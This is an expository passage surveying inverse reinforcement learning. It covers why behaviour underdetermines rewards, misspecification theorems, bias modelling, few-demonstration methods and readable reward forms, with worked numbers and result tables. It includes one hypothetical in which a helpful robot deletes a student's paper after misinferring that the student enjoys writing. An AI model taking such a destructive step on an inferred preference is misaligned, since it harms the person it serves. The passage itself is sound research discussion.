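Hyperbolic discounting can produce this behaviour even when Alice consistently values the reward at 2.5 times the disutility of the work. Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives one day after the work, and leave out the tiny penalty. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She decides to work tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same comparison again. On the last day the alternative is not doing the task, which is worth 0, so she works.

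### Ninety-nine dull days

A person might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the actions correctly. The correct explanation can predict all of them, but only if the observer also has an accurate model of how the person plans.

If the assumed model of the person is slightly inaccurate, the wrong reward can fit the data better than the right one. Suppose the "enjoys boredom" account gives each of the 99 dull days a probability of 0.99 and the final day 0.01. The whole record then has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0037. A rival account with the right goal but a rough model of planning might give every action a probability of 0.94, for a total of 0.94¹⁰⁰ = 0.0021. A method that picks the most likely reward would choose the wrong one. The mistake would become obvious if a shortcut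 to the goal appeared, because the first account predicts that the person will ignore it.

Short records make this worse. A recording of ten consecutive days chosen at random from the hundred has only a 1 in 91 chance of including the final day. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research on what data IRL needs to learn human values, gives a similar example in which part of a run is consistent with a reward in any of six states.

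### A variable that nobody recorded

*Data for IRL* also describes an experiment that resembles the room with the locked chest. On a grid, the agent must pick up a key in one corner and then open a chest in another. The recorded runs did not include whether the agent had the key. Maximum entropy IRL then placed reward along the agent's path and failed to capture the connection between the key and the chest.

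If the model omits the key variable, the agent appears to walk to the first corner, change nothing and leave. A competent agent would make that detour only if something on the way were worth having. A reader of the learned reward would conclude that the agent likes certain squares, when it only passes through them to get the key.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, the later version of the method, did much better in this experiment. The report of the experiment doesn't explain why. It may be because the chest seems to open by chance when the key is unrecorded, and the older version handles chance outcomes incorrectly. The later version still doesn't solve the general problem of missing variables, which also arises in hospital data when doctors act on something that nobody wrote down.

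False beliefs cause similar errors. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut will take the long way round, and an observer who assumes they know about it may infer that they enjoy the longer route. This can happen even when the record of states and actions is complete, because that record doesn't include the person's beliefs.

### Why simplicity can't separate values from irrationality

If the usual rules are wrong, the observer could try to infer the rule and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They model a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. For every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two, so even knowing the full policy doesn't rule out any reward.

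In the room, all of these explanations predict that the agent fetches the key and opens the chest:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| An open chest | Well |
| A shut chest | By choosing the worst plan for its own goal |
| Nothing | By doing the same thing whatever it wants |
| To perform each of these actions for its own sake | One step ahead |

Scientists usually deal with such a choice by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

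1. Any planner and reward that explain the policy can be turned into the policy by a very short program, which just applies the planner to the reward. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce the third and fourth explanations in the table. These are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns the first explanation into the second. The two are therefore about equally simple.

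The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since an artificial language could give any chosen explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

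Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can produce the observed behaviour there too. When the decision rule is known, a second environment can often reduce the ambiguity. Here the observer also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as a belief about what counts as approximately rational. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out learning what people want. But inferring someone's reward always requires a judgement about their competence that the data can't supply.

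### How much error the usual rules tolerate

An observer may assume that the agent chooses actions by one of the standard rules when the agent actually follows a different one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the learned reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so these conditions cover only errors in the assumed rule.

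The rule in which the agent makes mistakes now but expects none later is the most robust. It gives a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the agent's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. An agent that picks up the key 55% of the time and waits otherwise meets this condition, even if the assumed rule predicts a different percentage. Alice does not, because she waits on eight days when she should have worked, and neither does the person who never takes the short cut. Random errors are therefore much less harmful than systematic ones.

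A stricter standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best ones. By this standard, both that rule and the soft-optimal one are robust only to a wrong temperature. The assumption that the agent always acts optimally is not robust to any error by either standard.

Under these conditions, a nearly correct reward still counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the distance between rewards. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are even slightly wrong, the standard rules can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

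Their example for the dynamics is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three outcomes. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If both treat leftward moves as the mirror image, with the signs reversed, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. If the floor isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who is wrong about whether the floor is slippery could therefore get a preference backwards.

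An observer can rule out that example by limiting the reward to states and actions, because it needs a reward that depends on the outcome of a move. This limit doesn't rule out the example for the discount factor. Like the key bonus, that example relies on rewards and penalties that cancel only at the right γ, so a small error in γ matters only if they are large. If a reward function gives 900 for picking up the key and subtracts 1,000 on the next step, using γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9 leaves a net loss of 10, which could easily outweigh the chest. With a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, the loss is only 0.01. Worst-case theorems of this kind cover every possible reward function, including ones that few observers would consider plausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't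 exclude the true one.

### Small errors in the rule, large errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative result and a positive one. They measure the rule's error by the KL divergence, the average log of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to the probability the rule gives it.

The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, there is a possible person whose behaviour is within that tolerance of the assumed rule in every state, but whose reward the observer infers very inaccurately. The proof constructs this person by making the exact actions in the data much more likely under the true reward. Each of these actions occupies a tiny interval, so this greatly changes the likelihood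 of the data while barely affecting the person's overall behaviour.

Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can exceed half the square of the largest possible distance between two rewards. This is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of a range can't be wrong by more than half the range, so the squared error is at most a quarter of that square. A tiny error in the rule can still cause a huge error in the reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's biases would have to match the recorded actions exactly.

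Their positive result is a bound on the average error in the reward parameters:

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Here c is the minimum curvature of the log-probability of each action as the reward parameters change. The argument is simplest with plentiful data. Under the assumed rule, the fitted parameters predict the person's actions at least as well as the true parameters do. The true parameters give an average log-probability that is below the best possible by exactly the KL divergence, so the fitted parameters can improve on it by at most that amount. Moving a distance x from the fitted parameters lowers the average log-probability by at least cx²/2, so if the true parameters are a distance x away, cx²/2 can't exceed the KL divergence.

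For example, suppose a person is indifferent to a lamp. The assumed rule predicts that they will switch it on 50% of the time, but out of habit they do so 60% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.02. At temperature 1, the fitted weight on the lamp is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, although the true weight is 0. If the observer limits weights to between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound on the error is 0.62, which is reasonably informative. If weights can range from −6 to 6, c is 0.0025 and the bound is 4. More data would only make the observer more confident that the person likes the lamp.

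The bound has three conditions that matter here:

- Only one reward may fit best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this, as the weight on daylight does.
- Every action's log-probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.
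- The true reward must be the one that fits the data best under the correct rule. With ten demonstrations it usually isn't, so sampling error comes on top of the bound.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the risk of slipping, and the error in the reward stayed small when the divergence was small. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed rule from near-optimal play towards a model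 of these players, the error in the reward fell steadily.

In each experiment, however, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the horizontal position of the landing pad. With twenty weights to infer, several of them poorly determined, a bias in the person's behaviour could affect the estimates of any weights that correlate with it.

### Modelling the biases or learning them

Psychology offers more realistic models of how people make decisions. Researchers have built IRL methods for agents that discount hyperbolically, avoid risk or hold false beliefs about the dynamics. A known bias can even make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives an example with two possible rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which is larger. An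 optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

The observer has to choose the right bias, though. Shah and colleagues point out that if the observer attributes the graduate student's lateness to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A robot trying to help might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

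Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They represented the person's planner by a neural network that takes an environment and a reward and outputs a policy. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments, and also one of two further things:

- The observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the observer then holds it fixed and adjusts the reward in the other tasks until the predicted policy matches the person's.
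- The person is close to optimal. The observer starts from an optimal planner and learns the planner and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's planner, using simulated agents in small navigation tasks with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner produced better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which worsened the estimates far more than learning the biases improved them. They concluded that a practical method would need to combine learning with some knowledge of human biases.

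### Learning to read rewards from behaviour

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. One part of the network condenses recorded runs into a short description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task, so a person could point at an object instead.

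With enough training data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction provably approaches the average reward given the observed behaviour. As in Bayesian IRL, this average is useful for choosing actions but can explain the agent poorly. The theorem also assumes that the training tasks come from the same distribution as the new ones.

In one experiment with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the place where the arm should put an object. On a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means being at the goal throughout, a policy trained on the reward the method inferred scored 0.82, and one trained on the true reward scored 0.90. Behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored about 0, but they had no access to the training tasks, so the comparison mainly shows that gestures are useless to a method that treats them as attempts at the task.

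In a harder test, the arm drew a circle around a consistently wrong position. The network could still work out the goal, because the error followed a pattern that it had seen in training. The scores depended heavily on the amount of training data:

| Training tasks | States with known rewards, per task | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
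| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The choice of training states also mattered, because when the data left out regions that a policy might explore, the network could give those regions spuriously high rewards, which the policy then exploited. This is a particular concern in a world with a million states. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the tasks differed only in the position of the goal, so the experiments don't show whether the method could discover which of twenty variables a person cares about.

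### Why few demonstrations make the repairs harder

A richer rule has more unknowns to estimate from the same demonstrations. In the calculation for Alice, working today is worth −1 + R/(1 + k). This equals 0.25 if R is 2.5 and k is 1, but also if R is 1.5 and k is 0.2. To separate how much she values the task from how heavily she discounts it, the observer has to see her choose with different delays. Ten records of the same choice at the same delay are not enough. The analysis that allowed for discounting avoided a confident mistake about Alice, but for this reason it did not determine what she wants.

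With little data, the observer also can't tell whether a repair is needed. In the lamp example, the person's habit made a difference of ten percentage points. After ten choices, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 16 points, which is too large to detect the habit. After 100 choices it is about 5 points, and the difference starts to become detectable. Even then, the observer can't tell a habit from a liking for the lamp without other evidence, because a weight of 0.41 fits the frequency exactly.

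*Data for IRL* suggests getting the extra information from other people's behaviour, since people share many values, and using it as a starting point, or building in stronger psychological assumptions. Supervised Reward Inference takes a similar approach. In one test, it worked fairly well from a single noisy demonstration because it had learned from more than a thousand other tasks. But each source replaces evidence about the individual with an assumption that they resemble others. For a bee or a songbird, there may be no tasks with known rewards to learn from.

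## Simulated tests with few demonstrations

Nobody can look up a songbird's true reward, so researchers mostly test IRL methods on simulated agents whose rewards they chose themselves. The standard test has four steps:

1. Write down a reward and hide it from the learner.
2. Compute a good policy for that reward and record a few runs of it.
3. Fit a reward to the recorded runs.
4. Score the fitted reward against the hidden one.

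### Three ways to score a learned reward

Experimenters most commonly score a fitted reward by training a new policy on it and measuring how much of the hidden reward that policy collects. They can also measure the distance between the fitted reward and the hidden one. To test transfer, they can train the new policy under dynamics that the learner never saw.

These scores can disagree completely. In the room with the locked chest, feature matching gave a weight of 0.74 to the key and 0.67 to the chest, although the true weights are 0 and 1. Suppose the experimenter tests this reward in the original room, in a room where a push-button opens the chest, and in a third room where the button works but the chest stays open only while the key hangs on a hook:

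| Test | Result | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a retrained policy, original room | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Distance between the learned and true weights | 0.81 | 0 |
| Return of a new policy, push-button room | 8.1 | 9 |
| Return of a new policy, room with the hook | 0 | 9 |

The error does not show in the original room. In the push-button room, the planner fetches the key before pressing the button, which adds one step. In the room with the hook, it takes the key and never gets the chest open. A transfer test therefore exposes an error only if the new dynamics separate the variables the learner has confused.

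The key-bonus reward differs from the true reward in most situations but produces exactly the same behaviour, so a useful measure of distance between rewards has to ignore potential shaping.

Studies also scale their scores differently. Some divide each return by the expert's, while others set the worst possible run to 0 and the best to 1, so a random choice can score 0.4 or more. Comparing methods within a study is safer than comparing results across studies.

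### Borrowing from related tasks

When demonstrations of one task are scarce, there may be plenty of others. Lifelong IRL, which dates from 2018, handles tasks one after another and builds each task's reward weights from a few shared blocks. It first fits the new task alone by maximum entropy IRL, which gives weights α. It then looks for a combination of blocks, Ls, that minimises

(α − Ls)ᵀH(α − Ls) + μ × (sum of the absolute values of s)

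Here L contains the blocks, s sets how much of each to use, and the μ term penalises using many of them. H is the curvature of the fitting loss, so the method stays close to α where the demonstrations are informative and relies on the blocks where they aren't.

Suppose the totals for the key and the chest each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and fitting the new task alone gives each a weight of 0.5. If earlier tasks produced a block containing only the chest, the best combination, ignoring the μ term, gives the chest 0.99 and the key 0, with a mismatch of 0.01. If the block contains only the key, the weights are swapped and the mismatch is the same. The earlier tasks therefore determine which object gets the weight, and the new demonstrations can't correct it.

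In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) use related tasks to train a neural reward. Their learner has 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. It can practise the target task but not the related ones. The reward combines a discriminator with a measure of how far the learner has strayed.

The discriminator, d, takes a whole demonstration and a single state-action pair, and estimates the probability that the pair comes from an expert at the demonstrated task. Its positive examples combine a demonstration with a pair from the same task, and its negative examples use pairs from other tasks or from the learner's own attempts. It can learn from many tasks how a demonstration relates to expert behaviour, and apply this to a task with only a few demonstrations.

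A discriminator gives little guidance once the learner is far from anything an expert would do. Liu and Zhang therefore add a proximity function, p, which estimates the number of steps back to the nearest expert state. Training raises p for every state the learner visits, with two restrictions: p must be 0 at expert states, and it can't drop by more than 0.001 in one step. This limits p to 0.001 times the length of the shortest path back that the learner has found. The full reward for a step from s to s′ is

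d(s,a) + 100 × (p(s) − p(s′))

Moving from 30 steps away to 29 adds 0.1 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 0.1. Ignoring discounting, this second term is potential shaping. It helps the learner navigate but carries no information about what the expert wants.

The discriminator's score is also hard to interpret as a preference. In one test, the target task is to put a purple block on a blue one, and a related task is to put the purple block on a green one. Experts at both tasks pick up the purple block, so this step appears in both the positive and negative examples. An ideal discriminator would score it lower than a step found only in the target task. The score therefore depends on which other tasks are in the collection.

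Liu and Zhang tested the method on nine simulated tasks, in which starting positions and often the layout varied from run to run. Planners and hard-coded controllers supplied the demonstrations. These are some of the success rates, next to those of whichever of nine other methods did best on each task:

| Task | Target demonstrations | Liu and Zhang's method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
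| Navigate a maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Average of all nine tasks | – | 81.2% | 56.5% |

Each figure averages five training runs, and some are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for locking a door is about ±32 points. The older IRL methods did badly. GAIL averaged 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL averaged 26.1%, while plain behaviour cloning averaged 37.2% from the target demonstrations alone. Liu and Zhang conclude that inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly when there is so little data and so much variation.

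The related tasks contributed a lot. Without them, the method did about as well in most environments as it did with the proximity term alone. For block stacking, four related tasks worked better than two, but eight worked no better than four. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method no longer had a clear advantage.

Liu and Zhang didn't test what happens when the related tasks are misleading. Their method requires demonstrations from the same agent in the same kind of environment. They also scored only success at the task, and they acknowledge that the reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it develops along with the original one. The results therefore show that related tasks can improve behaviour, but not whether the reward depends on the right variables. The lifelong IRL experiments did compare the recovered rewards with the hidden ones, as well as the resulting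 values.

### Separating goals from dynamics

Borrowing is harder when the learner's body or surroundings differ too. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) use demonstrations of a simulated cheetah walking backwards using only its front leg and forwards using only its back leg. From these, they try to learn a reward for walking forwards using only the front leg, a combination that no demonstration shows.

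Their method trains two neural networks to summarise states. One network is meant to capture the dynamics, such as which leg works, and the other the goal. Training pulls together the dynamics summaries of states that share the same dynamics and the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running, even if the goals differ. It pushes apart the dynamics summaries of states that differ in dynamics or phase, and it treats the goal summaries in the same way. The reward for a state then compares it with expert states in the same phase:

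(similarity to the experts' average dynamics summary) + (similarity to their average goal summary)

For the new combination, the first average comes from demonstrations with the same dynamics and the second from demonstrations with the same goal.

The learner gets one complete run of states, without actions, for each familiar combination, and a random 20% of the states from one expert run of the new combination. On four simulated bodies, new policies earned between 0.93 and 0.97 of the expert's return, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 for the best alternative on each. Using a single network instead of two separate ones reduced the score for a four-legged robot from 0.93 to 0.27. In a harder test, a robot arm had to feed a simulated person, give them a drink or scratch them while avoiding a pillar. It succeeded 62% of the time, twice as often as with the next-best method.

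However, much of the missing information came from the new combination itself. When Gui and colleagues reduced the share of its states from 20% to 10%, the cheetah's score fell from 0.95 to 0.53. It was 0.27 at 5% and 0.04 with no such states, where the alternatives did no better. In theory, the familiar combinations are enough if the networks separate goals from dynamics perfectly and some policy can match both averages at once. These results suggest that at least one of those conditions was not met.

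Gui and colleagues also checked the separation directly, and it was incomplete. A small classifier identified the goal from the dynamics summary 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It identified the dynamics from the goal summary 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The method needs correct labels for the dynamics, goal and phase. Its performance fell gradually as random label errors increased, and more slowly than the alternatives' did. Grouping the runs by their joint readings recovered 95.6% of the missing dynamics labels, but a disabled leg is easy to spot in joint readings. Gui and colleagues didn't test labels that were consistently wrong, such as a mistaken division of the task into phases.

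The method doesn't isolate what the agent values, despite the name of one of its networks. The hidden reward depends only on the state, whereas the learned reward also depends on the labels and is higher when the agent resembles an expert at the same stage. In the room, it could reward the agent for holding the key during the stage when experts hold it. Gui and colleagues used the hidden reward only to score behaviour, so they didn't test for this kind of error.

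### Preferring simple rewards

An observer can also make up for missing evidence by assuming that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this assumption to rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and then heads home. For a soft-optimal agent, any choice of the value function V gives a reward that explains the policy. When rewards change, the observer has to choose a V for every time step, which makes the reward even more ambiguous.

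Their first method chooses the values that make the reward change as few times as possible. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, then starting another. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the observer doesn't know. If each step's reward fills one column of a table, the number of features needed is the table's rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute that is easier to minimise.

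For the first method, they hid a reward with five changes in a windy grid of 25 squares, with runs of 50 steps. They scored how well the estimated periods matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give:

| Demonstrations | Match with true periods | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

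These numbers are very large for such a small world. The method estimates the probability of each action separately for 1,250 situations, one for every square at every time step. With 200,000 demonstrations, each situation has about 8,000 observations on average. At the confidence level that Shehab and colleagues used, that is enough to estimate the logarithm of a probability of 0.2 only to within about 0.14, but some of the changes in reward were smaller than 0.1. With ten demonstrations, most situations would have no observations.

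With too little data, the method found fewer changes than there were, never more. This error is conservative, but a reader could still take a lack of evidence of change to mean that the preference was stable. If the true reward drifted gradually, the method would probably report a few abrupt changes.

Shehab and colleagues tested the second method on a hidden reward for being at a "home" square or a "water" square, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered clear maps of both features, but before drawing the maps, they aligned the results with the true features, which someone studying a real animal couldn't do. The rank of the table doesn't determine the features uniquely, because "home plus water" and "home minus water" can express exactly the same rewards as "home" and "water".

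The recovered rewards also transferred well when the learner had the exact policy. In a grid with added walls, they predicted behaviour with a log-likelihood of −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for maximum entropy IRL. In a grid with squares that trap the agent, the figures were −1.244, −1.222 and −1.328. This study tests the reward's structure directly, but on a small grid and with far more data than most observers have.

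In the room, a preference for rewards with few variables would favor a reward for the chest alone over one that also includes a bonus for the key, even if the designer did reward the agent for picking up the key.

### Asking a language model which features matter

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they can often guess what a person might care about in a familiar scene. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, combine such guesses with IRL in a method called ALGAE:

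1. Fit weights to the current features and plan the best run under the resulting reward.
2. Show a language model this run and a demonstration, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the language model write code to compute the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Refit the weights by maximum entropy IRL and plan a new run.
5. Stop if the new run is close enough to the demonstration. Otherwise, return to step 2.

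The comparison in step 2 can prevent some cases of mistaking a means for an end. If the feature list already includes "chest open", a planner that knows how the lock works will fetch the key too, so there is no difference to explain and no reason to add the key. But if the list doesn't yet include "chest open", the language model might suggest the key first. ALGAE never removes a feature, so the key would stay on the list, and IRL might give it a substantial weight.

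One set of tests involved a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, with 97 numbers describing each state. Peng and colleagues hid a preference, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop, and then moved the goal to see whether the learned reward still worked. On a scale from the worst possible run to the best, the scores were:

| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Language model chooses features and weights | IRL on all 97 numbers | Random run |
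|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Stay close to the table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Avoid the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

IRL on the full state did about as well as choosing at random, which suggests that it fitted accidental patterns in the demonstrations. The language model alone did better but proposed many irrelevant features. ALGAE did best on three of the four preferences and scored 0.99 or 1.00 on simpler grid tasks. It also outperformed the language model alone on a real mobile robot, with three human demonstrations per task.

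Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's assumptions match what the person wants. The demonstrations are supposed to catch bad suggestions, but in the experiments the stopping test compared runs using the true features, which the learner wouldn't have in practice.

ALGAE produces a short list of named features with weights, which is what a reader needs. However, the reported scores measure behaviour rather than how often the list was correct. Moving goals and objects catches some errors, but Peng and colleagues point out that a robot can keep a cup upright while also pursuing irrelevant features. A list with several irrelevant features could therefore still score well.

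A later method tests for irrelevant variables more directly. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give the learner an instruction with each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then minimises

(maximum entropy loss) + λ × (change in reward when an irrelevant number changes)

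To compute the second term, the method adds random noise to each unmarked number in turn. The method penalizes a learned reward that depends on an unmarked number, but the reward can still depend on one if the demonstrations strongly support it.

This flexibility matters because the language model makes mistakes. With clear instructions, it marked every relevant number, but 21% of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", that figure rose to 47%. Comparing the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person meant reduced it to 29%, but the model then missed 12% of the relevant numbers. These mistakes seriously harmed performance when Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers, but did much less harm when they used the penalty instead.

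In simulation, each preference had ten demonstrations or fewer. A version of the method that used the instructions without marking relevant numbers needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. Hwang and colleagues then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, 24 for each of 50 preferences. When they added noise to the irrelevant numbers, the rewards learned by their method varied least. The runs selected using these rewards were also closer to the best available.

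The test does give evidence about which variables a reward depends on, but training penalises almost exactly what the test measures, so a low score is nearly guaranteed when the marks are correct. A low score also shows only that the reward ignores irrelevant variables, not that it has the right sign or shape for the relevant ones.

### What simulated experts can't show about people

A simulated expert usually has a fixed reward, and the experimenter knows which variables it contains, whereas a person may have no such reward, or one that depends on something nobody recorded. Some simulated experts also lack a reward. The hard-coded controllers in Liu and Zhang's tests follow instructions without maximising anything, so although the tests define success, there is no underlying reward for an observer to recover.

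Simulated experts also tend to behave as the learner assumes. Shehab and colleagues, for example, assume a soft-optimal agent and generate their data from one. None of the simulated experts described here procrastinates like Alice or takes a long route because it doesn't know about a shortcut, so these simulations can't measure how much such behaviour would distort the learned reward.

The tests with human demonstrators only partly fill this gap. The operator in Peng and colleagues' study and the two experts in Hwang and colleagues' study moved the robots according to preferences that the experimenters had specified. The tests therefore show that the methods can cope with imperfect human movements, but not that they can discover people's own preferences.

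How serious this is depends on what the learned reward is for. The success rate is the right score for a robot that has to open a drawer. But a high return in a simulation is weak evidence about what a person values, because the reward that overvalued the key also earned a perfect score in the original room.

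## Rewards written as feature lists, trees, programs and automata

To find out which variables a learned reward depends on, a reader has to examine the reward as well as the behaviour it produces. Some methods make this easier by restricting the reward to a readable form, such as a short formula, a few yes-or-no questions or a page of code. The restriction can reduce accuracy if the true reward doesn't fit the form. A readable reward can include only the variables that someone supplied.

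### Building combinations of features

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised an algorithm called FIRL that finds useful combinations of features itself, such as speeding near police. The designer supplies a large collection of component features, which are simple tests such as "driving at speed 4" or "police car nearby". FIRL then alternates between two steps:

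1. Find a reward for every state under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, staying as close as possible to what the current features can express.
2. Fit a regression tree to this reward, which sorts states by asking yes-or-no questions about the component features. Each path through the tree is a conjunction, such as "speed 4 and police nearby", and becomes a feature for the next round.

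The result is a list of conjunctions, each with a reward. In the room, the list could include "chest open and lamp lit". A user can also apply the list in any new environment where its features have meaning.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated motorway with many irrelevant features. One expert, the "lawful" driver, avoided speeding in the right-hand lane, and an "outlaw" avoided speeding near police. These are the results for the lawful driver:

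| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's feature matching | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

MMPBoost, an earlier method, also builds combinations of features but cannot discard irrelevant ones. When Levine and colleagues started it from a single useful feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. FIRL's reward was both readable and the most accurate in this test. FIRL still mispredicted over a fifth of the actions, but its feature totals were so close to the expert's that most of these differences probably mattered little.

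Twenty yes-or-no variables give about 3.5 billion conjunctions, because each variable can be required to be true, required to be false or left out. The demonstrations can't distinguish many of them from each other. If the agent never puts down the key, "chest open" and "chest open and key in hand" are true at exactly the same steps. A preference for short conjunctions would favour "chest open" here, but "key in hand" is just as short and is true at nearly all the same steps. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian method to search for conjunctions. Their method also needs a designer to define the component features.

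### Selecting terms for a formula

When a robot's state is a list of continuous numbers, it may be unclear which tests to supply. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the state variables and all products of two or three of them. With 17 variables, this gives 1,139 candidate terms, of which the method keeps between 10 and 20.

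The method selects features by assuming, as early maximum entropy IRL does, that the log-probability of a run equals its return plus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should then have higher totals in more probable runs, or lower totals if the agent avoids it. The method estimates each run's probability from how often similar states and transitions occur in the demonstrations. It then tests each candidate feature separately for correlation with the log-probability, keeps the highest-ranked and fits their weights by maximum entropy IRL.

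Baimukashev and colleagues used 150 demonstrations from trained agents and compared the true returns of policies trained on the learned rewards:

| Robot | Selected terms | State variables only | AIRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,514 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
| Walker | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
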